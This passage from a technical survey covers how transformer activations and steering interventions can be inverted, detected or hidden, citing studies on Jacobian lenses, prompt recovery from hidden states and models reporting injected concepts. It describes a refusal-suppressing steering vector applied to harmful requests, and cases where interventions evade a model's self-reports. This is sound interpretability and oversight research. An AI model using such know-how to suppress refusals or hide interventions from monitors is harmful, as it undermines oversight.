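Trained models don't store their context in a form that is so easy to recover. Brunner and colleagues also trained maps to recover the tokens one, two and three places to the left or right of a state. These maps found some of the neighbours, but far fewer than the maps for the state's own token, and they did worse at greater distances and in deeper layers. The candidates were again only the few dozen tokens of the same input. Rep2Text, which is nonlinear and uses a language model, still missed many tokens when it reconstructed short passages from a single last-token state. A linear map with a lookup would probably do worse, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

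This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who has the states at every position, because each token then has its own d-dimensional state. It does apply to an attacker who has only the final state, inferred from one set of logits. A linear map can recover that state exactly from the logits, but it almost certainly can't recover the prompt exactly from the state.

### Contextual Residual Inversion and changes of prompt type

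The preprint *Contextual Residual Inversion in Transformer-Based Large Language Models* measures how well its linear operators reconstruct the residual stream at each layer of a model with frozen weights. According to its abstract, the experiments used synthetic prompts and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. They varied the token type, the layer, and how predictable the wording was. Reconstructions in deeper layers showed "substantial directional drift and energy compression", and reconstruction quality correlated mildly across prompts with the coherence of the model's output.

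Little information about this work is public. Its entry on the preprint site Sciety has an abstract but no author names, and the abstract gives no formulas, scores or model name. It also doesn't precisely define the operators' inputs and targets, or terms such as "re-alignment ratio", so nobody could repeat the experiment from it. It mentions no comparison with a constant guess. If "energy compression" means that the reconstructions are shorter than the true states, it needs no special explanation, because any regression on noisy data shrinks its estimates. The preprint is at most weak evidence that linear inversion works.

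Its most interesting claim, that the operators transfer poorly between types of prompt, seems compatible with Yom Din and colleagues' finding that forward maps transfer well between Wikipedia and news sentences. Both of those sources are ordinary edited English, so they differ much less than, say, prose and lists of code. When Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps on one source and tested them on the other, the share of matching top predictions in a 24-layer GPT-2 fell by only 5.5% and 8% in the two directions, relative to maps fitted on the same source. In BERT, the change was about 1% or less.

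Backward maps may also be more fragile than forward ones when the type of prompt changes, even if the model processes both types in the same way, because a backward map depends on how the earlier states are distributed as well as on what the layers do to them. In the example h′ = 2h + noise, suppose that a new type of prompt has earlier states with variance 4 instead of 1. The forward slope is still 2, but the covariance of h and h′ is now 8 and the variance of h′ is 20, so the best backward slope rises from 0.25 to 0.4. On the new prompts, the old slope recovers 69% of the variance in the earlier states, and the new slope recovers 80%.

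The nonlinear layers add to this problem because they can process two types of prompt differently, which changes the forward map as well. One could fit a separate matrix for each type, but this requires knowing a prompt's type before recovering it. Training one matrix on a broad mixture removes that requirement, but the result may not fit any single type well. To measure the loss in accuracy, a researcher would have to fit the map on some types of prompt, test it on others, and report the relative error beside that of a constant guess. Inserting the estimates back into the model, as in activation patching, would then show whether the remaining error affects the model's output.

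## Linear approximations around a single input, and when they can be inverted

A local inverse comes from the model's derivatives at one prompt, so computing it requires the weights and that prompt. It can estimate a small change made to an earlier state, but it can't reveal an unknown prompt.

### From a small change to the Jacobian

Write F for the layers between an early state h and a later one. If someone adds a small vector d to h, the later state changes by

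F(h + d) − F(h) ≈ Jd

where J is the Jacobian at h. The entry in row i and column j of J is the derivative of the i-th later entry with respect to the j-th earlier entry. Attribution patching uses the same approximation for a single output score, so it needs only a gradient. Here the output is a whole vector, so J is a matrix.

To estimate d, one runs the unmodified prompt, subtracts its later state from the observed one to get the change y, and solves Jd = y. If J is invertible, the estimate is J⁻¹y. Otherwise one can use the pseudo-inverse, which gives the shortest vector d that brings Jd as close as possible to y.

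Suppose a layer squares its input and the unmodified state is 1, so that J = 2. A change of 0.01 in the input raises the output from 1 to 1.0201. Dividing the increase by J gives an estimate of 0.01005, which is off by 0.5%. A change of 1 raises the output to 4, and the estimate is 1.5, which is off by 50%.

Repeating the step from the new estimate reduces the larger error. At 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, the output is 6.25 instead of 4 and the derivative is 5, so the next estimate of the modified state is 2.5 − 2.25/5 = 2.05, close to the true value of 2. But each step uses a different matrix, so this is a nonlinear search, like the optimisation attacks described earlier.

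### Small singular values amplify errors

Even a perfect linear approximation can be hard to invert. The singular value decomposition of J finds perpendicular directions in the earlier state that J maps to perpendicular directions in the later one. J multiplies the length along each direction by a number called its singular value, and inversion divides by the same number. A change along a direction whose singular value is zero has no effect on J's output. A change along a near-null direction, whose singular value is close to zero, has an effect so small that slight errors can hide it.

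The matrix J = diag(2, 0.01) doubles the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a hundredth, so it maps the change d = (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.001). An error of 0.01 in each coordinate of the result makes the observed change (0.21, 0.011). Dividing by the singular values then gives (0.105, 1.1) as the estimate of d. Its first coordinate is 5% too large, and its second is 11 times the true value.

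The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is 200 here. It is the largest factor by which inversion can magnify relative error. In this example, an error of 7% in the later change becomes an error of 707% in the estimate, a factor of 100.

Ridge regression limits the damage by penalising long estimates:

estimate of d = (JᵀJ + kI)⁻¹Jᵀy

Without observation errors, ridge returns the component of d along a direction with singular value s multiplied by s²/(s² + k). With k = 0.01, this factor is 0.998 for the first coordinate and 0.0099 for the second. The results for the noisy observation are:

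| Method | Estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | (0.105, 1.1) | 707% |
| Ridge, k = 0.01 | (0.105, 0.011) | 63% |
| Inverse without the second direction | (0.105, 0) | 71% |
| Always guess zero | (0, 0) | 100% |

Ridge prevents the large error, but it doesn't recover the second coordinate. Even without noise, its estimate would be about 0.001 instead of 0.1 because of its bias. If the true second coordinate were 1, the noisy estimate would still be only 0.02.

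The residual connection makes single layers easier to invert. If a layer adds g(h) to the state h, its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of g. If the Jacobian of g never multiplies a vector's length by more than 0.5, the singular values of the layer's Jacobian all lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so its condition number is at most 3. For ten such layers, the bound is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Real layers may be better or worse conditioned than this, but because the bound grows with each layer, there is reason to invert across as few layers as possible.

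### Golden's exact linear system for one input

A Jacobian describes how the output changes with the input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't generally reproduce the output. Golden found related matrices that do. The method works because many parts of a transformer have the form A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input. Freezing A(x) at its value for a particular input leaves a linear function.

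Golden freezes three kinds of term:

- In normalisation, the number that divides the state.
- In attention, the softmax weights, so that each head takes a fixed weighted sum of linear functions of the states.
- In the MLP, the gate. Llama 3 multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear function of the state, and only the linear function remains variable.

The model's output stays the same, because Golden only instructs the software to treat these terms as constants when it computes derivatives. The result, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, has one matrix for each input token. If x₀ to x_k are the token embeddings, the final output vector y is

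y = J₀⁺x₀ + J₁⁺x₁ + … + J_k⁺x_k

The plus sign here marks a detached Jacobian, not a pseudo-inverse. The equation reproduced the output vectors of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ at 32 bits and 10⁻³ at 16 bits. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it probably comes from rounding. The method requires linear layers without bias terms, which many open models have.

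But the detached Jacobian is the wrong matrix for recovering an intervention. Take the activation function Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the linear map 0.881x, which reproduces this output exactly. The ordinary derivative at 2 is 1.091, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762. If an intervention raises x from 2 to 3, the output rises by 1.096. Dividing this rise by the ordinary derivative gives 1.005, close to the true change of 1. Dividing it by the frozen slope gives 1.244, because the frozen slope leaves out the change in the sigmoid.

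The equation's matrices differ for every input sequence, so it is not a linear model of the network in general. Golden expects the matrices to be very different even a short distance away in embedding space, and therefore calls the system "pointwise" linear. Finding an exact matrix is also unremarkable, because yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y for any nonzero input x and any output y. Golden's matrices are informative because they come from the model's own weights and activations.

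These matrices can't be used to recover an unknown prompt, because computing them requires the prompt's embeddings. Even if someone supplied the matrices, the equation for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B would give only 3,072 numbers to solve for 24,576 unknowns.

The individual matrices are also close to rank one. Golden measured their stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if a matrix has only one nonzero singular value and equals the width if all are the same. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama. A low stable rank limits how large the small singular values can be, though it doesn't prove that they are zero. In a 3,072-dimensional matrix with a stable rank of 1.06, the smallest singular value is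 at most 0.44% of the largest, so the condition number is at least 226.

The stable rank of the combined map from the input to a given layer fell steadily with depth. This suggests that inverting many layers at once would be harder than inverting a few, although the evidence is indirect because a local inverse needs the ordinary Jacobian. For longer inputs, Golden computes only the largest singular values and their directions, which is enough to interpret a prediction, but inversion also depends on the smallest ones.

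Some of these directions do resemble the input. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main input directions in Llama 3.2 3B matched the embeddings of words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the main output directions matched possible next words such as "most".

Golden also took matrices from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of another prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that prompt's state at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued the sentence with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this pilot result as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. But one would also expect this result because the matrices are nearly rank one, and so push almost any input towards the same few output directions.

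### The Jacobian lens and its average matrix

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average ordinary Jacobians over many prompts to get one matrix for each layer. Their Jacobian lens works like the logit lens, but first multiplies the state by the average Jacobian from that layer to the end of the model:

lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J_avg h))

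where U is the unembedding and norm is the final normalisation. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Within each sequence, it includes the effect of the state at every position on the final states at the same position and all later ones. Each sequence needs one backward pass for every entry of the final state, and each pass gives one row of the Jacobian for all layers. The output of the lens is a ranking of the tokens that a state tends to make more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

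The researchers tested the lens on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Across six sets of such prompts, the lens recovered the intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and so did a version averaged over only ten sequences. The lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage. The tuned lens often shows the final answer too early and so hides the intermediate step.

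The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the answer. Each token has a lens direction, the gradient of that token's score with respect to the state. They used a pseudo-inverse to find how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The pseudo-inverse here separates two components of a single state and does not invert any layers.

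When De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran their steering-vector test with summaries of the lens's top ten tokens, the language model picked the right concept for 85.3% of the vectors built from texts and 71.4% of those trained to produce behaviours.

Inverting the average Jacobian wouldn't give a reliable local inverse. In the absolute-value layer, the Jacobians 1 and −1 can each be inverted, but an equal mix of them averages to 0, which has no inverse. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the Jacobians that were averaged. In four open models, they found that the largest singular values of the average Jacobian differed markedly from those of individual Jacobians.

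They also show what determines which directions survive. For a direction v of length one, the length of J_avg v is the product of three factors:

- The average length of the response to v over prompts and later positions.
- The fraction of this length that remains after averaging over later positions.
- The fraction of that result that remains after averaging over prompts.

In the absolute-value example, the responses have an average length of 1, but they cancel when averaged over prompts. A small singular value in the average matrix can therefore mean that responses differ between prompts, even if no prompt loses the information. Averaging can also hide a loss of information. If the Jacobian along a direction is 2 for one prompt and 0 for another, the average is 1, even though the second prompt loses everything along that direction.

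In open models, the lens's leading directions produced larger and more consistent responses across prompts than random directions did. But when Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state with a small number of lens directions, typically about 25, these never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens's output was mostly uninterpretable, and the directions for the whole vocabulary lay mainly in a small subspace. *U-Space* (2026) describes a later variant, the R-Lens, that changes the backward pass to limit accumulated errors and gives clearer results in early layers.

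### Directions for reading and for writing

A direction that is good for reading a concept from a state may be a poor direction to add to that state. In the earlier example, where J = diag(2, 0.01), suppose the output score is the sum of the two later coordinates. The gradient of this score is (2, 0.01), so the score depends almost entirely on the first earlier coordinate. Adding the gradient to the earlier state changes the later one by (4, 0.0001). Raising both later coordinates by 1 requires adding (0.5, 100), which points in a very different direction. The gradient is the most efficient way to raise the score by a small amount, but adding it doesn't produce a chosen later state. An average gradient may not even be efficient for a particular prompt.

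Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, tested both uses in language models that receive images through a small trained adapter. In the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, they added the lens direction for "cat" to the hidden states at the image tokens that showed a dog, scaled to 20% of those states' average length. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 tests (12 images at two layers each). Random directions and two other controls did so at most once. The model still named the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 tests.

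The same procedure changed at most one of 12 answers in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, at any strength. Lee and colleagues report that the directions can sometimes be used to read a concept in these models even though adding them has no effect. Reading was also weak in these models, which makes the contrast less clear. The models also differed in family and training, so size may not be the cause. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did not replicate on another small model.

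Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a lens can detect a concept even when that concept does not affect the output. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the passage. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

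### When a local inverse is justified

A local inverse needs a reference run of the same prompt in the same model, without the intervention. If the assumed prompt is wrong, the difference between the two states includes the effect of the wrong words. Hidden states should match the reference run up to rounding error at every position in layers before the intervention, and in every layer at positions before the first modified token. A mismatch means the prompt, the weights or the assumed location is wrong. If the intervention modified every position and only a later layer is visible, this check is impossible, and the prompt has to be known from another source.

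The intervention also has to be small enough for the linear approximation to hold. You can test this by making known changes of a similar size, halving them, and checking that the later change they cause halves too. In the squaring example, a change of 0.01 has 2.005 times the effect of a change of 0.005, but a change of 1 has 2.4 times the effect of a change of 0.5. A change that is a small fraction of the state's length can still move a softmax or a gate into a different range, so relative size is not a sufficient guide. Steering vectors strong enough to change an answer, such as those in Lee and colleagues' experiment, need this test.

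A smaller change isn't always easier to recover, because observation errors then matter more. If the observed change in the squaring example has an error of 0.01, the two sources of error in the estimate are:

| True change | Error from the linear approximation | Error from the observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5% |

The best range of intervention sizes depends on the model's curvature, the precision of the recorded states, and the singular value along the intervention's direction. Storing states in 16-bit formats can hide small interventions that 32-bit states would reveal.

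To check the conditioning, one can multiply each singular value of J by the expected size of the change along its direction. A component is not recoverable if this product is below the observation error. In the two-coordinate example, the products are 0.2 and 0.001 and the error is 0.01, so only the first coordinate is recoverable. A sound estimate would report that coordinate and leave the other undetermined. Running the model forward with the estimate tests the linear approximation, but it can't detect this problem, because the estimate (0.105, 1.1) reproduces the observed change exactly even though its second coordinate is badly wrong. Known interventions from activation patching can reveal such errors if they include changes along the weak directions.

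Finally, the calculation has to include every position that the intervention affects. Suppose someone adds 0.1 at each of two positions, and the change observed later at the second position is the change added there plus half the change added at the first. The observed changes are then 0.1 and 0.15. Solving for the second position alone gives 0.15, which is 50% too large. Solving for both positions gives 0.1 at the first, whose effect of 0.05 is then subtracted from the 0.15 at the second to give 0.1. Because information only moves forward through the text, one can solve for more positions in the same way, from left to right.

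If the intervention was applied at only one position, the later positions provide additional measurements of it. Information that is faint at the modified position may be clearer at a later one that attended to it. To find which positions the intervention affects, one can make a known change at the suspected location and record where the later states differ from the reference by more than rounding error.

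For 20 tokens in a model of width 4,096, the full matrix has 81,920 rows and columns, or about 6.7 billion entries. Iterative solvers avoid storing it because they use only the products of J and Jᵀ with individual vectors, which forward and backward passes can compute. Stopping such a solver early has an effect similar to ridge regression, since the solver usually recovers the strong directions first and leaves the near-null ones close to zero.

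## Recovering an intervention from the activations it leaves

A local inverse needs an unmodified run of the same prompt for comparison, and an observer may not have one.

### What different observers can determine

Suppose someone adds a vector λv to the states after layer 10 at every position. From easiest to hardest, an observer may have:

| States available | What they determine | What stays uncertain |
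|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, with and without the intervention | λv exactly | How λv divides into strength and vector |
| A later layer, with and without the intervention | The parts of λv that the layers in between pass on | The parts that those layers suppress, and sometimes the layer of the intervention |
| The modified run only | In good conditions, that something changed | The prompt, and with it the unmodified states |

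Subtraction works in the first situation only if both runs process the same text. Once the steered model starts generating a reply, the unmodified model must be run on that reply instead of generating its own.

An observer with the weights can sometimes recover an intervention without the unmodified run. If they have the states that entered layer 10 at all positions, they can run the layer on those states and subtract the result from the states they observed after it. This doesn't require the prompt, and it separates interventions made at several layers.

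A difference at one position is not enough to identify the intervention that caused it. If the difference is (0, −3), someone may have added (0, −3) to every state, or may have set the second coordinate to zero where it happened to be 3. Other positions can distinguish these cases, because adding a steering vector produces the same difference everywhere.

### Why different interventions can leave nearly the same state

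If only a later layer is visible, some interventions become hard to tell apart. With the Jacobian diag(2, 0.01) from the previous section, the interventions (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.5) change the later state by (0.2, 0.001) and (0.2, 0.005). The second intervention is 3.6 times as long as the first, but the later states differ by only 0.004, which a recording error of 0.01 would hide.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this to an argument about outputs. If J is the Jacobian from the steered state to the logits and Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect on the logits. The final state at that position would do little to distinguish them, because the logits usually determine nearly all of it. A layer between the steered state and the final state might still reveal v₀ before its effect disappears.

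They infer from the models' large size that such directions exist. This evidence is indirect, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. But a direction with a very small effect is enough to prevent recovery in practice.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality, and then added random vectors perpendicular to each steering vector. Classifiers gave the texts nearly the same scores with and without the random vectors. The average standardised difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, adding a random perpendicular vector does not generally leave the model's computation unchanged, and a text classifier can miss large changes in hidden states. In one comparison, two sentiment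 vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 produced similar scores. Vectors that point in partly opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions, so the steering itself may have had little effect on the scores.

Interventions at different layers can also cause similar changes in the final layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's answers to maths problems, training one vector at one layer in each run. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they measured the average change that each vector caused in the final layer. The changes from any two layers had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, except that the change from the last layer's vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

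At a cosine of 0.75, the part of one change perpendicular to the other is still 66% as long as the whole change, so the final state may well contain some information about the layer. The changes formed two clusters, one for layers 0 to 17 and one for layers 18 to 26. All the vectors were also trained on the same task, which probably made their effects more alike than those of unrelated vectors.

The same study points to a difficulty for fixed inverses, which would have to return the same steering vector from changes that differ across tokens. One layer after the intervention, each token's change had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the average change. In later layers, the changes varied more, but their cosine similarities with the average stayed above 0.3.

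### A forward map from vectors to later changes

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, came closer to testing whether a matrix can describe what later layers do to an intervention. They fine-tuned models to report steering. In one of these, the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B, they added concept vectors after layer 28 and followed the resulting change in activations to layer 41. Vectors for different concepts initially pointed in different directions, but the changes turned towards a shared direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.75.

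The researchers then used 140 concepts to fit a matrix and a constant that predict the change at layer 41 from the injected vector. On 28 new concepts, the predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true changes, compared with 0.44 for the rescaled injected vector. A similar map for the model before fine-tuning reached 0.79.

The rescaled vector is a weak baseline. The changes have a cosine of about 0.75 with the shared direction, so always guessing that direction would score about 0.75. The part of the prediction that depends on the concept therefore adds much less to the score than the full margin over 0.44. Only that part is useful for inversion, because a component that every concept shares cannot be used to identify the vector.

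Adding the predicted change directly at layer 41 made the model report steering with a probability of 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 in a full steered run. The raw concept vector gave 0.326. This confirms that the prediction contains what triggers a report, but the shared direction may account for most of that effect.

### The decay of injected vectors

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tracked injected vectors through the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the residual streams of modified and unmodified runs at each layer after the injection. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, and the component of their difference along the injected vector decayed exponentially. The researchers describe this recovery as lasting from layer 2 to layer 30, but they plot the decay without stating its rate.

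Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively weakens the perturbation, but their measurements also fit other explanations, such as growth in the rest of the state. Suppose the unmodified state is (10, 0) and the intervention adds (0, 5). The cosine similarity between the unmodified and modified states is 0.89. If later layers lengthen the unmodified state to (50, 0) and the perturbation stays at (0, 5), the cosine similarity rises to 0.995 even though the perturbation is the same size. Von Strauss found that states in Llama and Qwen models get longer with depth.

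The component along the injected vector can also shrink because the change turns away from that vector. If a change of (1, 0) becomes (0.1, 0.9), this component falls by 90% while the change keeps about 91% of its length. The results from Gemma suggest turning is common. Measuring the length of the difference between the streams would distinguish a change that fades from one that turns, but Hahami and colleagues compared only the lengths of the streams themselves.

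A related effect appears in diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) describes probes that estimate from the hidden states how far this process has gone. Perturbing this signal at layer 6 barely changed the probes' estimates in the final blocks, unless the perturbation was extreme. The probes estimate only this one quantity, so these results don't show that the rest of the change to the hidden states had disappeared.

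Decay makes recovery less precise but doesn't by itself make it impossible. Suppose an injected component of 5 has decayed to 0.5 and the recorded states have an error of 0.05. Multiplying by 10 restores the component but also scales the error to 0.5, which is 10% of the component, compared with 1% before the decay. After another tenfold decay, the error is as large as the component. If the decay is exponential, each further layer multiplies the relative error by the same factor, and small interventions become unreadable first. If the change mainly rotates instead of shrinking, an inverse that accounts for the rotation could still recover the intervention, but simply subtracting the unmodified state would give a different direction from the steering vector.

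### Steered states that match no prompt

An observer with no unmodified run to compare against must first decide whether any prompt produces the observed states. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a steered state almost surely matches no prompt's state at the steered layer.

For example, suppose the only three prompts have the states 1, 2.3 and 4.1. Adding 0.5 gives 1.5, 2.8 and 4.6, none of which is the state of any prompt. Only a shift of exactly 1.3, 1.8 or 3.1, in either direction, can turn one prompt's state into another's, and a randomly chosen number has probability zero of being one of these.

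The proof applies the injectivity argument to the squared distance between the steered state and a candidate prompt's natural state. This distance depends on the steering vector as well as the model's parameters.

Researchers usually compute steering vectors by averaging the model's states over each of two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other, so the vectors are not random and depend on the same parameters as the states. Mishra and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for them. It assumes that each set has at least two prompts, that prompt lengths vary between the sets, and that no position has the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat formats violate the last assumption as written, because they begin every prompt with the same tokens. But the proof uses these assumptions only to rule out a vector that exactly equals the difference between the two states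 being compared, so a weaker assumption would probably be enough.

Someone could also deliberately choose a vector that makes a steered state match another prompt's natural state. A third theorem shows that even then, the states almost surely differ at the next position.

Activation patching creates this kind of match by design. A state copied whole from another prompt is one the model normally produces on that prompt, so an observer who sees only that position cannot detect the intervention. The states at earlier positions can reveal the patch because they come from a different text.

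Mishra and colleagues tested steering on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They used ten harmful requests with a vector that suppresses refusal, and ten other questions with a vector for an "evil" persona. SipIt, which tests candidate tokens one position at a time, recovered the prompts from unsteered states in all three models. With steered states, it found no match for the first token of any prompt in any model. A 4-bit version of the Llama model gave similar results.

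Processing inputs in batches introduces small numerical differences, so the researchers counted a token as a match if its state was about ten times closer to the target state than the next best candidate's. The search covered the whole vocabulary, so a failure at the first token rules out every prompt that lines up with the steered states position by position. It does not rule out longer prompts with other text in front, and the evidence against those comes from the theorem.

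The researchers then selected the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise only a few positions were wrong. For a request to write a hacking program, the only error was a special token at the end. When the model received the recovered prompt without steering, it refused as it normally would.

The prompt can thus still be recovered after an intervention that has no equivalent prompt. Let r be the true token's natural state and r′ another candidate's. The steered state, r + λv, is closer to r′ than to r only if the component of λv towards r′ is more than half the distance between them. If r and r′ are 2 apart and λv is a random vector of length 20 in 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically only about 0.3, well below the 1 required. The steered state is then far from every natural state, but r is still the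 nearest. This is consistent with a further test on Llama, where stronger steering did not make other tokens match.

The theorems exclude exact matches in exact arithmetic. They don't settle whether a prompt could come close enough to a steered state to have practically the same effect, a question Mishra and colleagues plan to study. Near matches may be more common in later layers if the modified stream does return towards the unmodified one.

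### From the recovered prompt to the steering vector

An observer might also be able to use the nearest-token result to recover the vector, although Mishra and colleagues did not test this. An observer who has the weights could run the recovered prompt without steering and subtract the resulting states from the observed ones. If the steering added the same vector at every position, the differences should all be equal. If they are (3, 1), (3, 1), (5, −2) and (3, 1), the third token is probably wrong. The observer can then subtract (3, 1) from the third observed state and search again for a token that matches exactly.

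This would be even easier with the many chat models that receive the same special tokens at the start of every conversation, because the natural states at those positions do not depend on what the user writes. If the steering covers those positions, the observer can subtract the natural state from the observed one to get λv before recovering any of the text. Subtracting λv at the other positions then leaves ordinary states, which SipIt can invert.

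Both shortcuts require states from the layer of the intervention. In later layers, the differences vary with the text and the nearest token may be wrong more often, so the observer may have to search for the prompt and the intervention together.

### Detecting a known vector

An observer who suspects a particular vector v can test for it without finding the exact prompt. Fonseca Rivera and Africa describe the best test under the assumption that natural states h follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The test computes

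score = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and reports an intervention if the score is high. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which natural states vary little. The distance between the average scores with and without steering, in standard deviations, is λ√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). If natural states have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.1 along another, adding 0.5 moves the score by 0.25 standard deviations in the first case and by 5 in the second.

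An observer with a list of possible vectors can compute a similar score for each and pick the highest. This identifies an intervention using linear functions of the state, but it can't reconstruct a vector that isn't on the list. The mean μ also depends on the prompt, so an observer who knows nothing about the prompt has to use a broader distribution, which makes detection harder.

### Models that report injected concepts

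A language model asked about its own activations also has no unmodified run to compare them with. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. The injected vectors represented 50 ordinary words. A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the concept correctly.

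Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported one. The model often missed weak injections, while strong ones made it talk about the concept without recognising it as injected. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100.

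Steering could make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Hahami and colleagues got the opposite result with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 0 and the greatest strength, injection shifted the logits towards "yes" by 3.19 when they asked about an injection, and by 3.22 when they asked questions such as whether the Earth is flat. The model's apparent detection accuracy of 97.3% was therefore not evidence that it detected injections.

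Models that detect an injection often misidentify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that a Qwen and a Llama model often reported an injection but guessed the wrong concept, frequently "apple". Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). "Apple" was also one of the most common false alarms in a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, so such answers may be default guesses.

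Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, separate naming a concept from detecting it by starting the model's answer with a statement that it has detected a thought, so that it only has to name the concept. They point out that naming can be easy merely because adding a "bread" direction in a late layer directly raises the score for "bread". Detection depended heavily on the concept. Of 500 concepts, 258 had detection rates below 32%, and a linear regression on the concept vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in these rates.

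Training makes reports much more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The results for four of them were:

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named correctly after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
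| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

In this evaluation, none of the trained models gave a false alarm on an unmodified run. But they had learned to recognise one kind of vector rather than any unusual state. Gemma correctly did not report 94% of random vectors, which it was trained to ignore. It also missed nearly all vectors extracted by principal component analysis, whose cosine similarity with the usual concept vectors was only 0.29. The absence of a report is therefore weak evidence that nobody intervened.

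### Locating an intervention with a linear probe

Finding where an intervention took place is easier than reconstructing it. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector into one of ten sentences and asked Llama which one it was. Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2 but fell to chance (10%) for injections at layers 11 to 20. Their more convincing explanation is that a late injection leaves too few layers for attention to carry the information to the answer and for the model to use it. They also attribute the drop partly to decay, but an early injection passes through more layers and so has more time to decay.

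Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's answers with those of a linear classifier applied to its hidden state. They used nine sentences and OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, and added a vector four times as long as a typical state. When they added the vector at layer 0, the classifier identified the sentence from the last token's state at layer 24 in 99.1% of cases, while the model answered correctly in 89.6%. When they added it at layer 6, the classifier was correct in 83.1% of cases and the model in 37.7%.

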